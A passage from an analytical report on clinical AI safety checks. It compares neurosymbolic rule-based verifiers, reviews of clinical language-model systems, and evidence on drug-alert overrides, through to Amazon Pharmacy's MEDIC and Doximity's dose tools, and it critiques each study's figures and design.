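The ontology helped the two large models when it was in RDF/XML. Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the ontology in functional syntax than with no ontology, although a reasoner would draw the same conclusions from either notation. On the six questions that required combining several axioms, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 46.2 to 36.0 with the RDF/XML version, but Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 33.9 to 45.4, so these few questions show no clear trend.

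Similarity is also a poor measure of truth, since "yes, it is a cheese pizza" and "no, it is not a cheese pizza" share most of their words. Two people answered every question in the study to produce the reference answers. They agreed 48% of the time by the similarity measure, but 76% of the time according to GPT-4o, which saw the ontology and both answers. Higher similarity scores therefore suggest that the models used the ontology, but do not show how many false statements it prevented.

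*Ensuring Inferential Reliability in Clinical LLMs* (2026) describes Logic-Constrained Prompt Learning, a more recent method that also relies on the prompt. It instructs Gemini 3.5 to reason within a formal proof system. A current model will probably follow such instructions far better than the models in the pizza study, but the prompt alone can't guarantee valid proofs.

### A review of 21 clinical systems

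Gorenshtein and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed clinical studies of neurosymbolic pipelines from January 2022 to January 2026. They found 3,166 records and included 21 studies, all published in 2025 or 2026. They do not mention an OWL reasoner in any of the 21 systems. Most used knowledge graphs, and others used existing vocabularies, hand-written rules or a logic program.

They sorted the systems into four patterns by how much control the symbolic part (the rules or the graph) has over the language model's output. The gains are relative improvements over each study's own baseline.

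| Pattern | Role of the symbolic part | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes facts the model has extracted, without checking them | 9% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Gives the model rules or approved terms before it writes | 16% | 3.1–82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Looks up relevant facts for the prompt | 26% | 3.7–125.6% |
| Iterative validation | Tests the output and can reject it | 40% | 5.3–60.5% |

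A constraint layer belongs in the last row. The review's general version uses the same feedback loop as the engine prototype but abstains if no draft passes within a fixed number of attempts.

The rising medians give the proposal limited support, because only 14 of the studies reported numerical comparisons and the ranges overlap a great deal. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not pool the results because the tasks, measures and baselines differed so much. The tasks included answering exam questions, sorting patients' messages by urgency and extracting cancer treatments from notes.

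Relative gains also depend heavily on the starting point. A system for sorting messages raised its F1 score from 0.27 to 0.88, a gain of 226%. The review's table gives this figure, but its text incorrectly gives 125.6%. A system that improved from 90% to 99% accuracy would show a relative gain of only 10%, although it would have removed nine-tenths of its errors.

The review also contradicts itself about the quality of the evidence. According to the abstract, all 21 studies have a high risk of bias, mainly because of weak analysis in 19 of them. But the table rates 15 studies as low risk overall and only three as high risk for analysis. The text attributes the high ratings partly to a lack of calibration, meaning a check that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, but the review's own methods exempt most studies from that requirement. Perhaps the table follows the final rules and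 the abstract an earlier version. Either way, a low rating in the table doesn't mean a study used a fair baseline.

#### Delay and cost

Gorenshtein and colleagues report delays of 2 to 88 seconds for iterative validation and costs up to 100 times higher. Neither figure is strong evidence about reasoners. In their table, the 88 seconds comes from a study of 20 eye patients that combined a knowledge graph with a probabilistic network. One of the retrieval systems, which has no veto, took about 70 seconds.

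The 100-fold cost comes from García-Barragán and colleagues' entity linking system and appears to result from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. Rules can even save money. In a study of 197,761 clinical notes, 99 rules selected the text about statins that GPT-4o needed to read, which cut calls to the model by 70% without losing any relevant notes.

Building the rules may be the larger burden. According to the review, experts spent 18 months encoding cancer staging rules for one system. Eight studies had trouble with outdated knowledge, and in six, false statements got past the symbolic component. One system accepted the claim that exercise causes sepsis, despite having a knowledge graph.

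### A logic program for sleep apnea

The review singles out a system with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for a language model alone. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support*, built it to identify patients at high risk of obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. The system, ProCDS, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. It works in four steps:

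1. A language model reads the medical protocol and the patient's record, and writes down rules and facts.
2. It goes over them again and adds what it missed.
3. It translates the rules and facts into Prolog, and a Prolog engine derives the diagnosis.
4. If the engine fails to produce a valid result, the language model revises the rules and facts, and the engine runs again.

The dataset covers 1,797 patients from a hospital in Shanghai. The published results for complete records include some baselines that the review leaves out.

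| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 82.58% |
| GPT-3.5, answering directly | 85.18% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 92.18% |
| ProCDS with Llama 3 (8B) | 99.49% |
| ProCDS with GPT-3.5 | 99.55% |

The review compares ProCDS using Llama 3 with GPT-3.5 in its worse configuration, so the two systems differ in language model as well as in the use of Prolog. When both use GPT-3.5 and the baseline is its better configuration, the improvement is 14 percentage points instead of 17. In the published peer reviews, one conference reviewer suggested testing Llama 3 by itself, but the final version of the ProCDS paper does not include that result.

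A bigger problem is how the researchers defined the correct answers. They drew up 14 rules with experts and classified a patient as high-risk if at least three applied. They appear to have scored the systems against these classifications. If so, a short program that applied the 14 rules to coded data would be 100% accurate without any language model. The 99.5% is then useful as a measure of how reliably ProCDS can turn a protocol and a record into working code, but it isn't evidence that the diagnoses are right.

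ProCDS also lacks the independence a constraint layer needs. The same language model writes both the rules and the facts, so if it misreads the protocol, Prolog will apply the wrong rule. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) also have a language model translate diagnostic manuals into a logic program, which an existing engine then uses to diagnose a patient. An expert could check such a translation once and reuse it for every patient, but rules written separately for each patient would need checking every time.

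#### What the correction loop fixed

With Llama 3, the fourth step raised accuracy on complete records only slightly, from 99.38% to 99.49%, a difference of two patients. It helped more when the researchers randomly removed information from some records, raising accuracy from 84.86% to 91.43%.

The step is partly meant to fill gaps in the patient's data. If a record lacks the body mass index, the language model may supply a fact that lets the engine finish. Such a guess can improve the score in an experiment, but in a clinic it would be an invented fact about a patient, which a constraint layer is supposed to catch. It would be safer to return "undetermined" when the data needed are missing.

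The loop also depends on the engine reporting a problem. On the incomplete records, the number of errors that Tan and colleagues counted fell from 205 to 78. An accuracy of 91.43% means about 154 patients still lacked a correct result. If the 78 errors are runs without a valid result, as seems likely, then the other 76 or so patients received a wrong classification with no sign of failure.

These figures don't quite fit the description of the experiment. The researchers report removing data for 10% of patients, or about 180 people, yet about 272 patients had wrong results before correction, compared with 11 when the data were complete. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

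ProofWriter, a public set of logic puzzles, is a fairer test of the method because its answers don't depend on the researchers' own rules. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules in English, followed by a statement that is true, false or unknown, much like the three verdicts of a reasoner. GPT-3.5, an older model, was right 49.7% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 78.6% with the logic engine Prolog. Because the puzzles have exact solutions, most of the remaining errors probably came from translating the English into Prolog.

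### An expert system for cancer scan reports

In *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports*, Prenosil and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract candidate facts from written reports. A separate expert system, a program that applies medical rules from human specialists, then checked those facts. The combined system had to extract 26 items and answer three questions for each of 206 consecutive PET/CT scan reports from patients with prostate cancer.

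| Question | GPT-4 alone | Physicians | GPT-4 with the expert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient qualify for the study? (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has the cancer come back? (F1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| What is the PSA level, a blood marker? (correct) | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

This is the most convincing of the medical experiments because it used real, consecutive reports, tested the same language model with and without the rules, and had the disagreements reviewed by someone who did not know the source of each answer. A perfect score on 206 reports is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

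The expert system made by far the largest difference on the question about study eligibility. Eligibility usually depends on several criteria at once, and rules are best at combining criteria exactly. GPT-4 was already good at finding a single number or recognising a recurrence, so the rules helped less with those tasks. Newer models would probably be better at all three tasks, leaving less for the rules to correct.

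The review also reports that the system blocked 100% of attempts to reveal patients' identities. That figure is based on two reports in which the researchers had deliberately left identifying details, both of which the system caught.

The task is also easier to check than treatment advice, because the researchers decided in advance which 26 items to look for and a check can readily detect when one is missing.

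### How firm the 40% is

The median gain of 40% for iterative validation seems to come from only four studies, because their results reproduce both the median and the range. The studies are by Tan and colleagues, Prenosil and colleagues, García-Barragán and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues. The Rezaei study tested a small language model with a medical knowledge graph on exam questions.

| Study | Result | Baseline | Relative gain | What the baseline was |
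|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | 73.9% | 70.2% | 5% | A larger medical language model |
| Tan and colleagues | 99.5% | 82.6% | 20% | A different language model |
| Prenosil and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.63 | 59% | The same language model without rules |
| García-Barragán and colleagues | 88.3% | 55.0% | 61% | A text-matching program |

Only Prenosil and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of adding rules to a language model. The 61% gain is closer to a measure of the effect of adding a language model, because it is the improvement of a system with GPT-4 over an older text-matching program at linking medical terms.

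With only four studies, small decisions can change the median a great deal. For Prenosil and colleagues, the review uses the result on the eligibility question. If it had used cancer recurrence, where the score rose from 0.95 to 1.00, the median would be about 13%. It would be about 20% if the review either left out the comparison with the text-matching program or added a liver disease system with a gain of 15%, which the review itself lists among those with repeated verification. All three alternatives are below the 26% for knowledge retrieval, so the apparent advantage of a veto over retrieval could easily be due to which results the reviewers counted.

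A veto may still be worth having for safety, because average accuracy can hide rare, dangerous errors. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to report how many harmful and how many harmless outputs the rules rejected.

### A guideline system and 30 physicians

*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) describes a system that uses newer language models and can veto their answers. The system answers questions about acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and related diseases. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash each propose an answer. A knowledge graph of the Tokyo Guidelines, an international standard for treating the disease, can reject proposals that violate its criteria, and an arbitration step picks the final answer.

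The system answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions correctly (96.7%). Ten surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency physicians 71.0%. But the expert panel that wrote the answer key also used the Tokyo Guidelines, while the physicians answered from memory. The result therefore shows that a system with the guideline at hand follows it more closely than physicians who have to remember it. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the system is a better clinician.

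The study also has no baseline for the language models alone, but the published figures give a lower bound on their accuracy. The two models chose the same answer to 27 questions, and all 27 answers were correct, so each model alone was right on at least 90% of the questions. The arbitration step, including the knowledge graph, can account for at most two of the 29 correct answers. The models' prompts also included the main guideline criteria, which may explain part of the models' own accuracy.

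The knowledge graph rejected two proposals during the evaluation, and both show what explicit rules can catch. One graded a case as mild even though the white blood cell count was above 18,000, which the guideline classifies as moderate. The other recommended immediate surgery for an unstable patient with severe disease. Such rules are simple and have clear thresholds, and breaking them could harm a patient.

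The system's one wrong answer was for a 58-year-old man with moderate disease, diabetes, heart failure and reduced kidney function. It recommended early surgery, while the panel preferred to drain the gallbladder first and operate later. Both models had correctly identified the grade of the disease and the higher surgical risk. The difficulty was in weighing the risk of surgery against the benefit, and the knowledge graph did not flag the recommendation.

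Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the physicians' total as 172 errors, but the counts for the three specialties add up to 204. It also reports one wrong answer by the system in each of two disease categories, although the system made only one error in total. These discrepancies don't change the broad result, but they make small differences in the paper hard to trust.

### Checks on looser text

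Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, tested a logic-based checker on material that was sometimes messier than exam questions and scan reports. A language model turns a claim and the relevant background knowledge into a logic program, in which every fact and rule has a label for properties such as its time, source or certainty. The checker looks for arguments against the claim and flags the claim if the probability that these arguments defeat it is above 0.9.

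In one test, Galitsky took 1,000 medical questions and answers and added incompatible details, such as a symptom that didn't fit, to 2% of them. The best version of the checker found the altered answers with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary logic program. But only 20 answers were altered, so a single answer can noticeably change the score. Catching 17 of them with five false alarms would give 0.81, and catching 16 with the same five false alarms would give 0.78. Randomly chosen details are also probably easier to spot than the errors language models make, which tend to be plausible.

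The checker did much worse on 1,200 synthetic descriptions of symptoms in patients' own words. The most elaborate version scored 0.33, while the ordinary logic program scored 0.39. About 50 of these cases, slightly more than 4%, contained an error. A checker that found 20 of the 50 errors and raised 50 false alarms would score 0.33. Galitsky attributes the poor results to implied symptoms and vague language, which also make text difficult to translate into logic.

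Hospital paperwork is a more promising use because its rules are explicit and many fields have fixed formats. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, built a pipeline in which a language model extracts information from eye clinic documents and 37 rules accept, flag or reject each field. They report 98.3% accuracy for clinical information and no rejected insurance claims. However, the study covers 24 documents from a single patient, and the paper has a placeholder, "K1", in place of the statistic for agreement between the human annotators.

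### A second language model as the checker

A developer who doesn't want to build an ontology can use another language model to review the draft. That model can process ordinary prose, so the draft doesn't have to be translated into logic. This kind of review reduced the potential for harm in Wu and colleagues' tests.

In the gallbladder study, the two models disagreed on three of the 30 questions, and the system's only wrong answer was on one of those three. A simple program that sent disagreements to a physician would have flagged that error, which the knowledge graph did not, and would have needed no encoded guideline apart from the criteria in the models' prompts. The models were correct on all 27 questions where they agreed. That result is encouraging, but two models can agree on a wrong answer, and the study doesn't establish how often this happens.

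Unlike a reasoner, a second language model used as a checker may flag a dangerous prescription on one run and miss it on the next, and its explanation may sound convincing without being the real reason for its result.

A pipeline for free text will usually need a language model to translate the draft into description logic. That model already processes every sentence and could report problems directly, so developers need to know how many more errors they would catch by passing its translation to a reasoner.

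None of these experiments answers that question. To answer it, physicians would first mark the errors in a large set of drafts from a current language model. Three checkers would then review the same drafts: a second language model without any rules, the same model with the relevant rules in plain English, and a pipeline that translates the drafts and runs a reasoner on the same rules. Researchers would count each checker's missed errors and false alarms. If the model with rules in English did as well as the pipeline, the case for formal logic would depend on its consistency and its justifications rather than the number of errors it catches.

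Such a study would have to be much larger than most so far. Distinguishing a checker that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 70% takes about 350 errors per checker, by the usual statistical standards and with a separate set of drafts for each. If one draft in ten contains an error that the rules cover, each checker would need about 3,500 drafts. Testing every checker on the same drafts would reduce the number, but physicians would still have to read far more than 30 questions or 24 documents.

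## Evidence from decision support and checkers in use

Hospital ordering software has used explicit drug rules to warn clinicians since at least the 1990s, on a far larger scale than any experiment with language models. Its rules and patient records are much like those a constraint layer would use, so experience with this software is the closest thing to long-run evidence about such a layer. The main difference is that clinicians, rather than language models, write the orders.

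### How an allergy alert works

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the alerts at a 1,306-bed university hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The software looks up the ordered drug and the recorded allergen in Multum, a commercial drug database, and recognizes three kinds of match.

| Match | What triggers the alert | Example | Share of alerts in 2023 |
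|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | The order is for the recorded allergen itself | Penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy | 9.7% |
| Probable | The two drugs belong to the same class | Codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy | 65.8% |
| Possible | The two drugs belong to the same broader allergen group | Furosemide, a diuretic, for a patient with an allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim | 24.5% |

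The alert halts the order. The clinician can accept the warning, or override it by picking a reason from a list and going ahead with the order.

A reasoner with the small penicillin ontology would raise the first two kinds of alert by inferring AllergyConflict, but it would need an extra axiom about cross-reactions to raise the third. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that basic systems raise only these three kinds of alert, while more complex ones also consider allergy test results and earlier doses that the patient tolerated.

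### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians often override medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

Clinicians can be right to override an alert. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians judged whether overrides were appropriate by checking them against patients' charts and guidelines. They considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

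| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% |

These ranges come from the individual studies in the review. The review's summary gives a minimum of 63.4% for allergy alerts, but no study that reported allergy alerts separately found less than 83%. The lowest and highest figures for drug interactions both come from intensive care, so the type of ward can't explain the difference between them. The judges' criteria and the choice of alerts probably matter more.

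Five of the 23 studies examined harm, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. Légat and colleagues found only one study of allergy alerts that measured outcomes, and in that study overrides rarely led to an adverse event.

Override rates have also risen over time. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, tracked opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The paper gives two different totals for these alerts, 342,338 and 355,179. Clinicians overrode about 85% of the alerts at the start of the period and 89.7% in 2013, while the number of alerts per year grew from 10,500 to 55,048. At one of the two hospitals, clinicians had overridden about half of all drug allergy alerts in 1995 and about 80% in 2002.

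The Boston clinicians paid some attention to what the alerts contained. When the earlier reaction had been potentially life-threatening, they overrode 70% of alerts for the recorded allergen itself and 90% of alerts for a related drug. Many of the recorded "allergies" were probably not allergies, since about 38% of the reactions were of kinds that don't involve the immune system, such as nausea, a common side effect of opioids.

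The newest and highest of these override rates comes from Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they saw in 2023.

### False allergy alerts

Masud and colleagues looked for false alarms by checking whether the patient had already received the drug. In 70% of the alerts, the hospital had given the patient the same drug before, and in 52%, it had done so after someone recorded the allergy. They suggest that software could perhaps safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

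The lower figure is the better guide, because in the remaining 18% every earlier dose came before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even the 52% figure is reliable only if those patients tolerated the drug. The researchers did not check what happened after each dose, so a patient who got hives again after another dose would count as having tolerated it.

The override rate hardly depended on whether the patient had received the drug before or how severe the recorded reaction was. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of it, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If they had considered each alert carefully, they would presumably have accepted more of the warnings about drugs the patient had no record of receiving. The researchers suggest that overriding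 may have become automatic. Physicians at the hospital told them that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

A description logic reasoner would have raised most of the same false alarms. The record listed an allergy to the ordered drug or a related one, so the alert followed logically from the rule, but the allergy entry was wrong or the rule was too broad.

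Corrections to the entries do not always last. Légat and colleagues describe patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite negative skin tests. Of the 55 who returned to the medical center within a year, 20 again had a penicillin allergy on record without a proper reason. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports a related problem in one hospital system, where most alerts were correct in content but many were not relevant to the patient.

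Recorded doses could help remove some false alarms without editing the allergy list. Before the reasoner starts, a program could check whether the patient has received the drug since the date of the allergy entry, with no new reaction on record. If so, it could exempt the patient from the allergy rule, as in the workaround for desensitized patients. Hospitals already record doses as coded data, so this step would not need a language model to read the notes. A weaker warning should probably replace the original one, since a reaction may have gone unrecorded.

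One wrong entry can also cause repeated false alarms. The Alabama alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 alerts each. Correcting that entry could prevent many later alerts, which makes it easier to justify having a pharmacist spend time on it.

### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

Even a fairly accurate checker will raise more false alarms than true ones if dangerous recommendations are rare enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose a language model makes 1,000 drug recommendations, of which 20 are contraindicated. A checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would, on average, correctly flag 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980.

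- Of the 20 contraindicated recommendations, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 acceptable recommendations, it passes 882 and flags 98.

The checker raises 116 alarms, and only 18 of them (16%) are real. In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are contraindicated, the share of alarms that are real is:

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

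| Contraindicated, per 1,000 | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 99% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Specificity matters much more here than sensitivity. If a checker caught all 20 contraindicated drugs but raised the same 98 false alarms, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 98.2%.

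In the last two rows, the language model improves and the checker stays the same. The checker has fewer dangerous recommendations to catch but raises almost as many false alarms, so each alarm is less likely to be correct. A checker that was worth its interruptions with a 2025 model might therefore stop being worth them after an upgrade to a 2026 model.

With a sound reasoner, false alarms come from outdated allergy entries, overly broad class rules and mistakes in translating the draft, so those are the things to fix. Incomplete contraindication data mostly lower sensitivity instead.

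### Alerts that change prescriptions

Alerts can be useful even when clinicians override most of them, because the few they accept may prevent serious harm. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies that compared prescribing with and without alerts. Prescribing improved with alerts in 58 of them. Improvement was less consistent in the randomized trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56).

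Results also varied by type of alert. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that tested them separately, dose-range checks in six of seven, and drug interaction alerts in only five of ten. However, at least three of the four allergy studies appeared in 2007 or earlier, so they may have little bearing on hospitals where clinicians now see a hundred thousand allergy alerts a year.

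Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers warn that studies with good results may have been more likely to be published.

#### Narrow rules

Clinicians seem to take alerts more seriously when the rules are narrow. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Unlike in Alabama, their response clearly depended on the patient's history. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken a drug of this type before, but only 37 of the other 949, about 4%.

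One randomized trial in Bell and colleagues' review took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. The software showed interaction alerts only for drug combinations that posed a high risk to intensive care patients. Patients received 12% fewer of these combinations.

#### Stricter stops

Making an alert harder to dismiss can also make it more effective. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a rule-based checker at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the checker flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions, at three levels.

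| Level | What the physician had to do | Flagged prescriptions that were not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The hospital presumably reserved mandatory stops for the clearest errors, so strictness alone doesn't explain the differences. Still, reminders stopped only one prescription in a hundred.

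The researchers report that the share of "rational" prescriptions rose from 95.2% to 96.8%. Both figures count every flagged prescription as an error, which assumes that the rules are always right. The hospital's pharmacists often disagreed with the rules. When a physician gave a reason for keeping a prescription, a pharmacist sometimes reviewed it and had 30 seconds to respond. Of the 1,089 prescriptions on which pharmacists reached a decision, they approved 868, or 80%.

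A checker can miss many errors without anyone noticing. From January to March, the system flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. Pharmacists revised the dosing rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April, and in May the system flagged 3,022 prescriptions. Physicians are unlikely to have changed their prescribing so suddenly. If the new rule is right, the old one had been passing thousands of wrong doses while the hospital's statistics showed almost no problem with the drug.

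Strict stops can also delay treatment that a patient needs. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a very hard-to-override alert that appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. Penn Medicine, which ran the trial, reports that clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients who needed one of the two drugs got it late, and a review board ended the trial after six months. None of the four was harmed. The strict alert had appeared 194 times, so it caused roughly one known delay for every 50 alerts.

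### Silent revision instead of an interruption

A constraint layer can avoid interrupting clinicians by having the language model revise the draft before they see it. A clinician who has dismissed many false alarms will probably dismiss the next one too, but earlier rejections don't change how the model processes a new one. Much of the evidence on overrides is about how people respond to repeated interruptions, so it doesn't apply to this design.

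False alarms still occur with silent revision, but their effect is different. A clinician can override a wrong warning, and overrides of allergy alerts are usually appropriate. A language model given a rejection and a list of reasons will probably comply. In the illustrative calculation, it would replace 18 dangerous recommendations and 98 good ones. The clinician would see only the replacements and might not realize that the model had first suggested a better drug.

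With 98 false vetoes for 18 correct ones, complying with every veto does more good than harm only if giving a contraindicated drug is, on average, more than about 5.4 times as harmful as losing a good recommendation. The loss may be trivial for a minor infection with several suitable antibiotics, but for a serious infection with one clearly best treatment it could be worse than the allergy risk, especially if the allergy entry is twenty years old and describes an upset stomach.

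Silent revision would also hide evidence that the rules need fixing. Researchers in Boston and Alabama could identify false allergy alerts because the software stores every alert and the clinician's response. If a language model drops amoxicillin without telling the clinician, nobody enters "patient has tolerated this before", and the wrong allergy entry stays on the record. The constraint layer should therefore log each rejected draft with the rule and facts behind the rejection. Pharmacists could then review a sample of the log and estimate how many rejections were wrong.

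It seems reasonable for the response to depend on the type of conflict. If a misplaced decimal point makes a dose ten times too high, the model can correct it without alerting the clinician. If a draft conflicts with an allergy entry, the system could keep the recommendation and add a short note about the conflict. That note is still an alert, but the model could make it more useful by first searching the record for earlier doses and reactions. None of the studies of alerts tested such a design, so the rate of harmful silent revisions is unknown.

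### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

The best evidence from a working system that combines a language model with explicit rules comes from Amazon Pharmacy, which tested MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") in its daily operations. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system.

When a prescription arrives, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in a standard form that the patient can understand, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A pharmacist then checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, it counts as a near miss. Methotrexate capsules, for example, are sometimes taken once a week, and a technician who types "daily" instead of "weekly" could cause the patient's death.

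MEDIC suggests the directions to the technician in three stages:

1. Hundreds of rules written with pharmacists expand abbreviations and clean up the text.
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, extracts the parts of the direction: the verb ("take"), the dose, the route, the frequency and any additional instructions. The researchers trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had labeled and 10,000 artificial ones assembled from their parts.
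3. A program puts the parts together in a fixed order and fills some gaps from a drug catalog, which draws on RxNorm, US Food and Drug Administration data and Amazon's own records.

Five safety rules, which the researchers call guardrails, can stop the third stage. MEDIC makes no suggestion in any of these cases:

- An extracted part conflicts with the catalog, for example "apply" for a tablet.
- The model has extracted two values for the same part, such as two doses.
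- There is a dose but no verb, and the drug requires one.
- The frequency is missing.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule, and the dose is missing.

Most of these rules resemble SHACL constraints, because they treat missing information as a fault. The rules are not a description logic ontology, and no reasoner draws inferences from them. MEDIC also has a narrower task than a clinical constraint layer. It checks whether the directions are complete and fit the drug, but not whether the drug is right for the patient.

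#### The comparison on 1,200 prescriptions

The researchers compared MEDIC with two systems that had no such guardrails. One was T5, a language model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and verified directions. The other was a 2023 version of Claude, with up to ten examples in the prompt. Reviewers examined the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have led to a near miss. T5 had 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best version of Claude had 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64). One of Claude's errors was to add an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could kill a patient. Current models are much stronger than either, so the ratios mainly describe the technology of that time.

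MEDIC did better than T5 because its guardrails stopped it from answering in about 20% of cases, a figure the researchers rounded for confidentiality. In the other 80%, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC.

T5 was roughly six times as likely to make an error in a case that the guardrails stopped as in one that passed, which shows how well they picked out the difficult cases. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, all in cases where it gave an answer, T5 made about 151. Of these, 58 were in those same cases and 93 were in the 20% of cases that the guardrails stopped. The exact figure is uncertain because the ratios have wide intervals and the 20% is rounded.

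These results also suggest that combining the two systems would work better than using either alone. If Amazon had used MEDIC's guardrails to decide when to answer and T5 to write the answer, there would have been 58 errors instead of 100. The guardrails were more valuable than MEDIC's extraction model, and T5's confidence scores could not replace them because those scores were misleadingly high in the difficult cases.

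However, the comparison somewhat favors MEDIC because it counts a stopped case as free of errors. A technician then has to type the directions without help, and technicians also make mistakes.

MEDIC can also compare a technician's finished directions with the doctor's original and flag differences. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past near misses. Every case contained an error, so the test measured sensitivity but not the false alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge that the flags performed differently in live use.

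#### The live result

When Amazon Pharmacy deployed MEDIC, near misses related to directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval, 26% to 40%). Technicians also adopted 28.5% more of the suggestions and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they adopted.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. The earlier system already combined rules with machine learning, so the 33% reduction shows the benefit of a better hybrid system, not of adding rules to a language model. Near misses are also an indirect measure of safety because they include only errors that pharmacists catch. If pharmacists trusted the suggestions more and checked them less carefully, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients. The paper does not report errors that reached patients. Even so, MEDIC is strong evidence that simple rules can work in a busy pharmacy if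 their task is narrow and a person handles the cases they stop.

### Commercial tools that look up doses

Companies now sell clinical AI tools with similar safeguards, but most published information about them comes from the companies themselves. Doximity states that its question-answering tool, Doximity Ask, takes drug doses, clinical scores and coded facts from a fixed set of validated tools rather than from the language model's memory. The company says each tool addresses a specific kind of failure, such as an invented dose or an arithmetic mistake.

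For common drug questions, the system can skip the language model. Doximity says that about 30% of questions concern drugs, and that it has peer-reviewed entries with no AI-generated text for more than 3,200 drugs. It also uses a knowledge graph called Pathway, which maps drug interactions and grades the strength of the evidence.

Looking up doses in this way prevents some errors that a constraint layer would otherwise have to catch. But the language model's query may still name the wrong drug or omit the patient's poor kidney function, and the lookup will then return a dose that is correct for the query but not for the patient. Checking the finished answer against the patient's record could catch some of these mistakes.

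Hughes reports that Doximity's verification tool outperformed general-purpose AI models in the company's own October 2026 research on dose errors. An independent test would be more convincing. Wolters Kluwer's *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026) promotes a competing approach, in which practising clinicians write and update the content behind the AI's dosing advice. That is a sensible way to build such a tool, but it doesn't show how often the advice is right.

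Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask came first in the NOHARM comparison of clinical AI systems, although the head of its competitor OpenEvidence disputes the accuracy of its score. Most harmful errors in that comparison were omissions, which a dose lookup cannot prevent.
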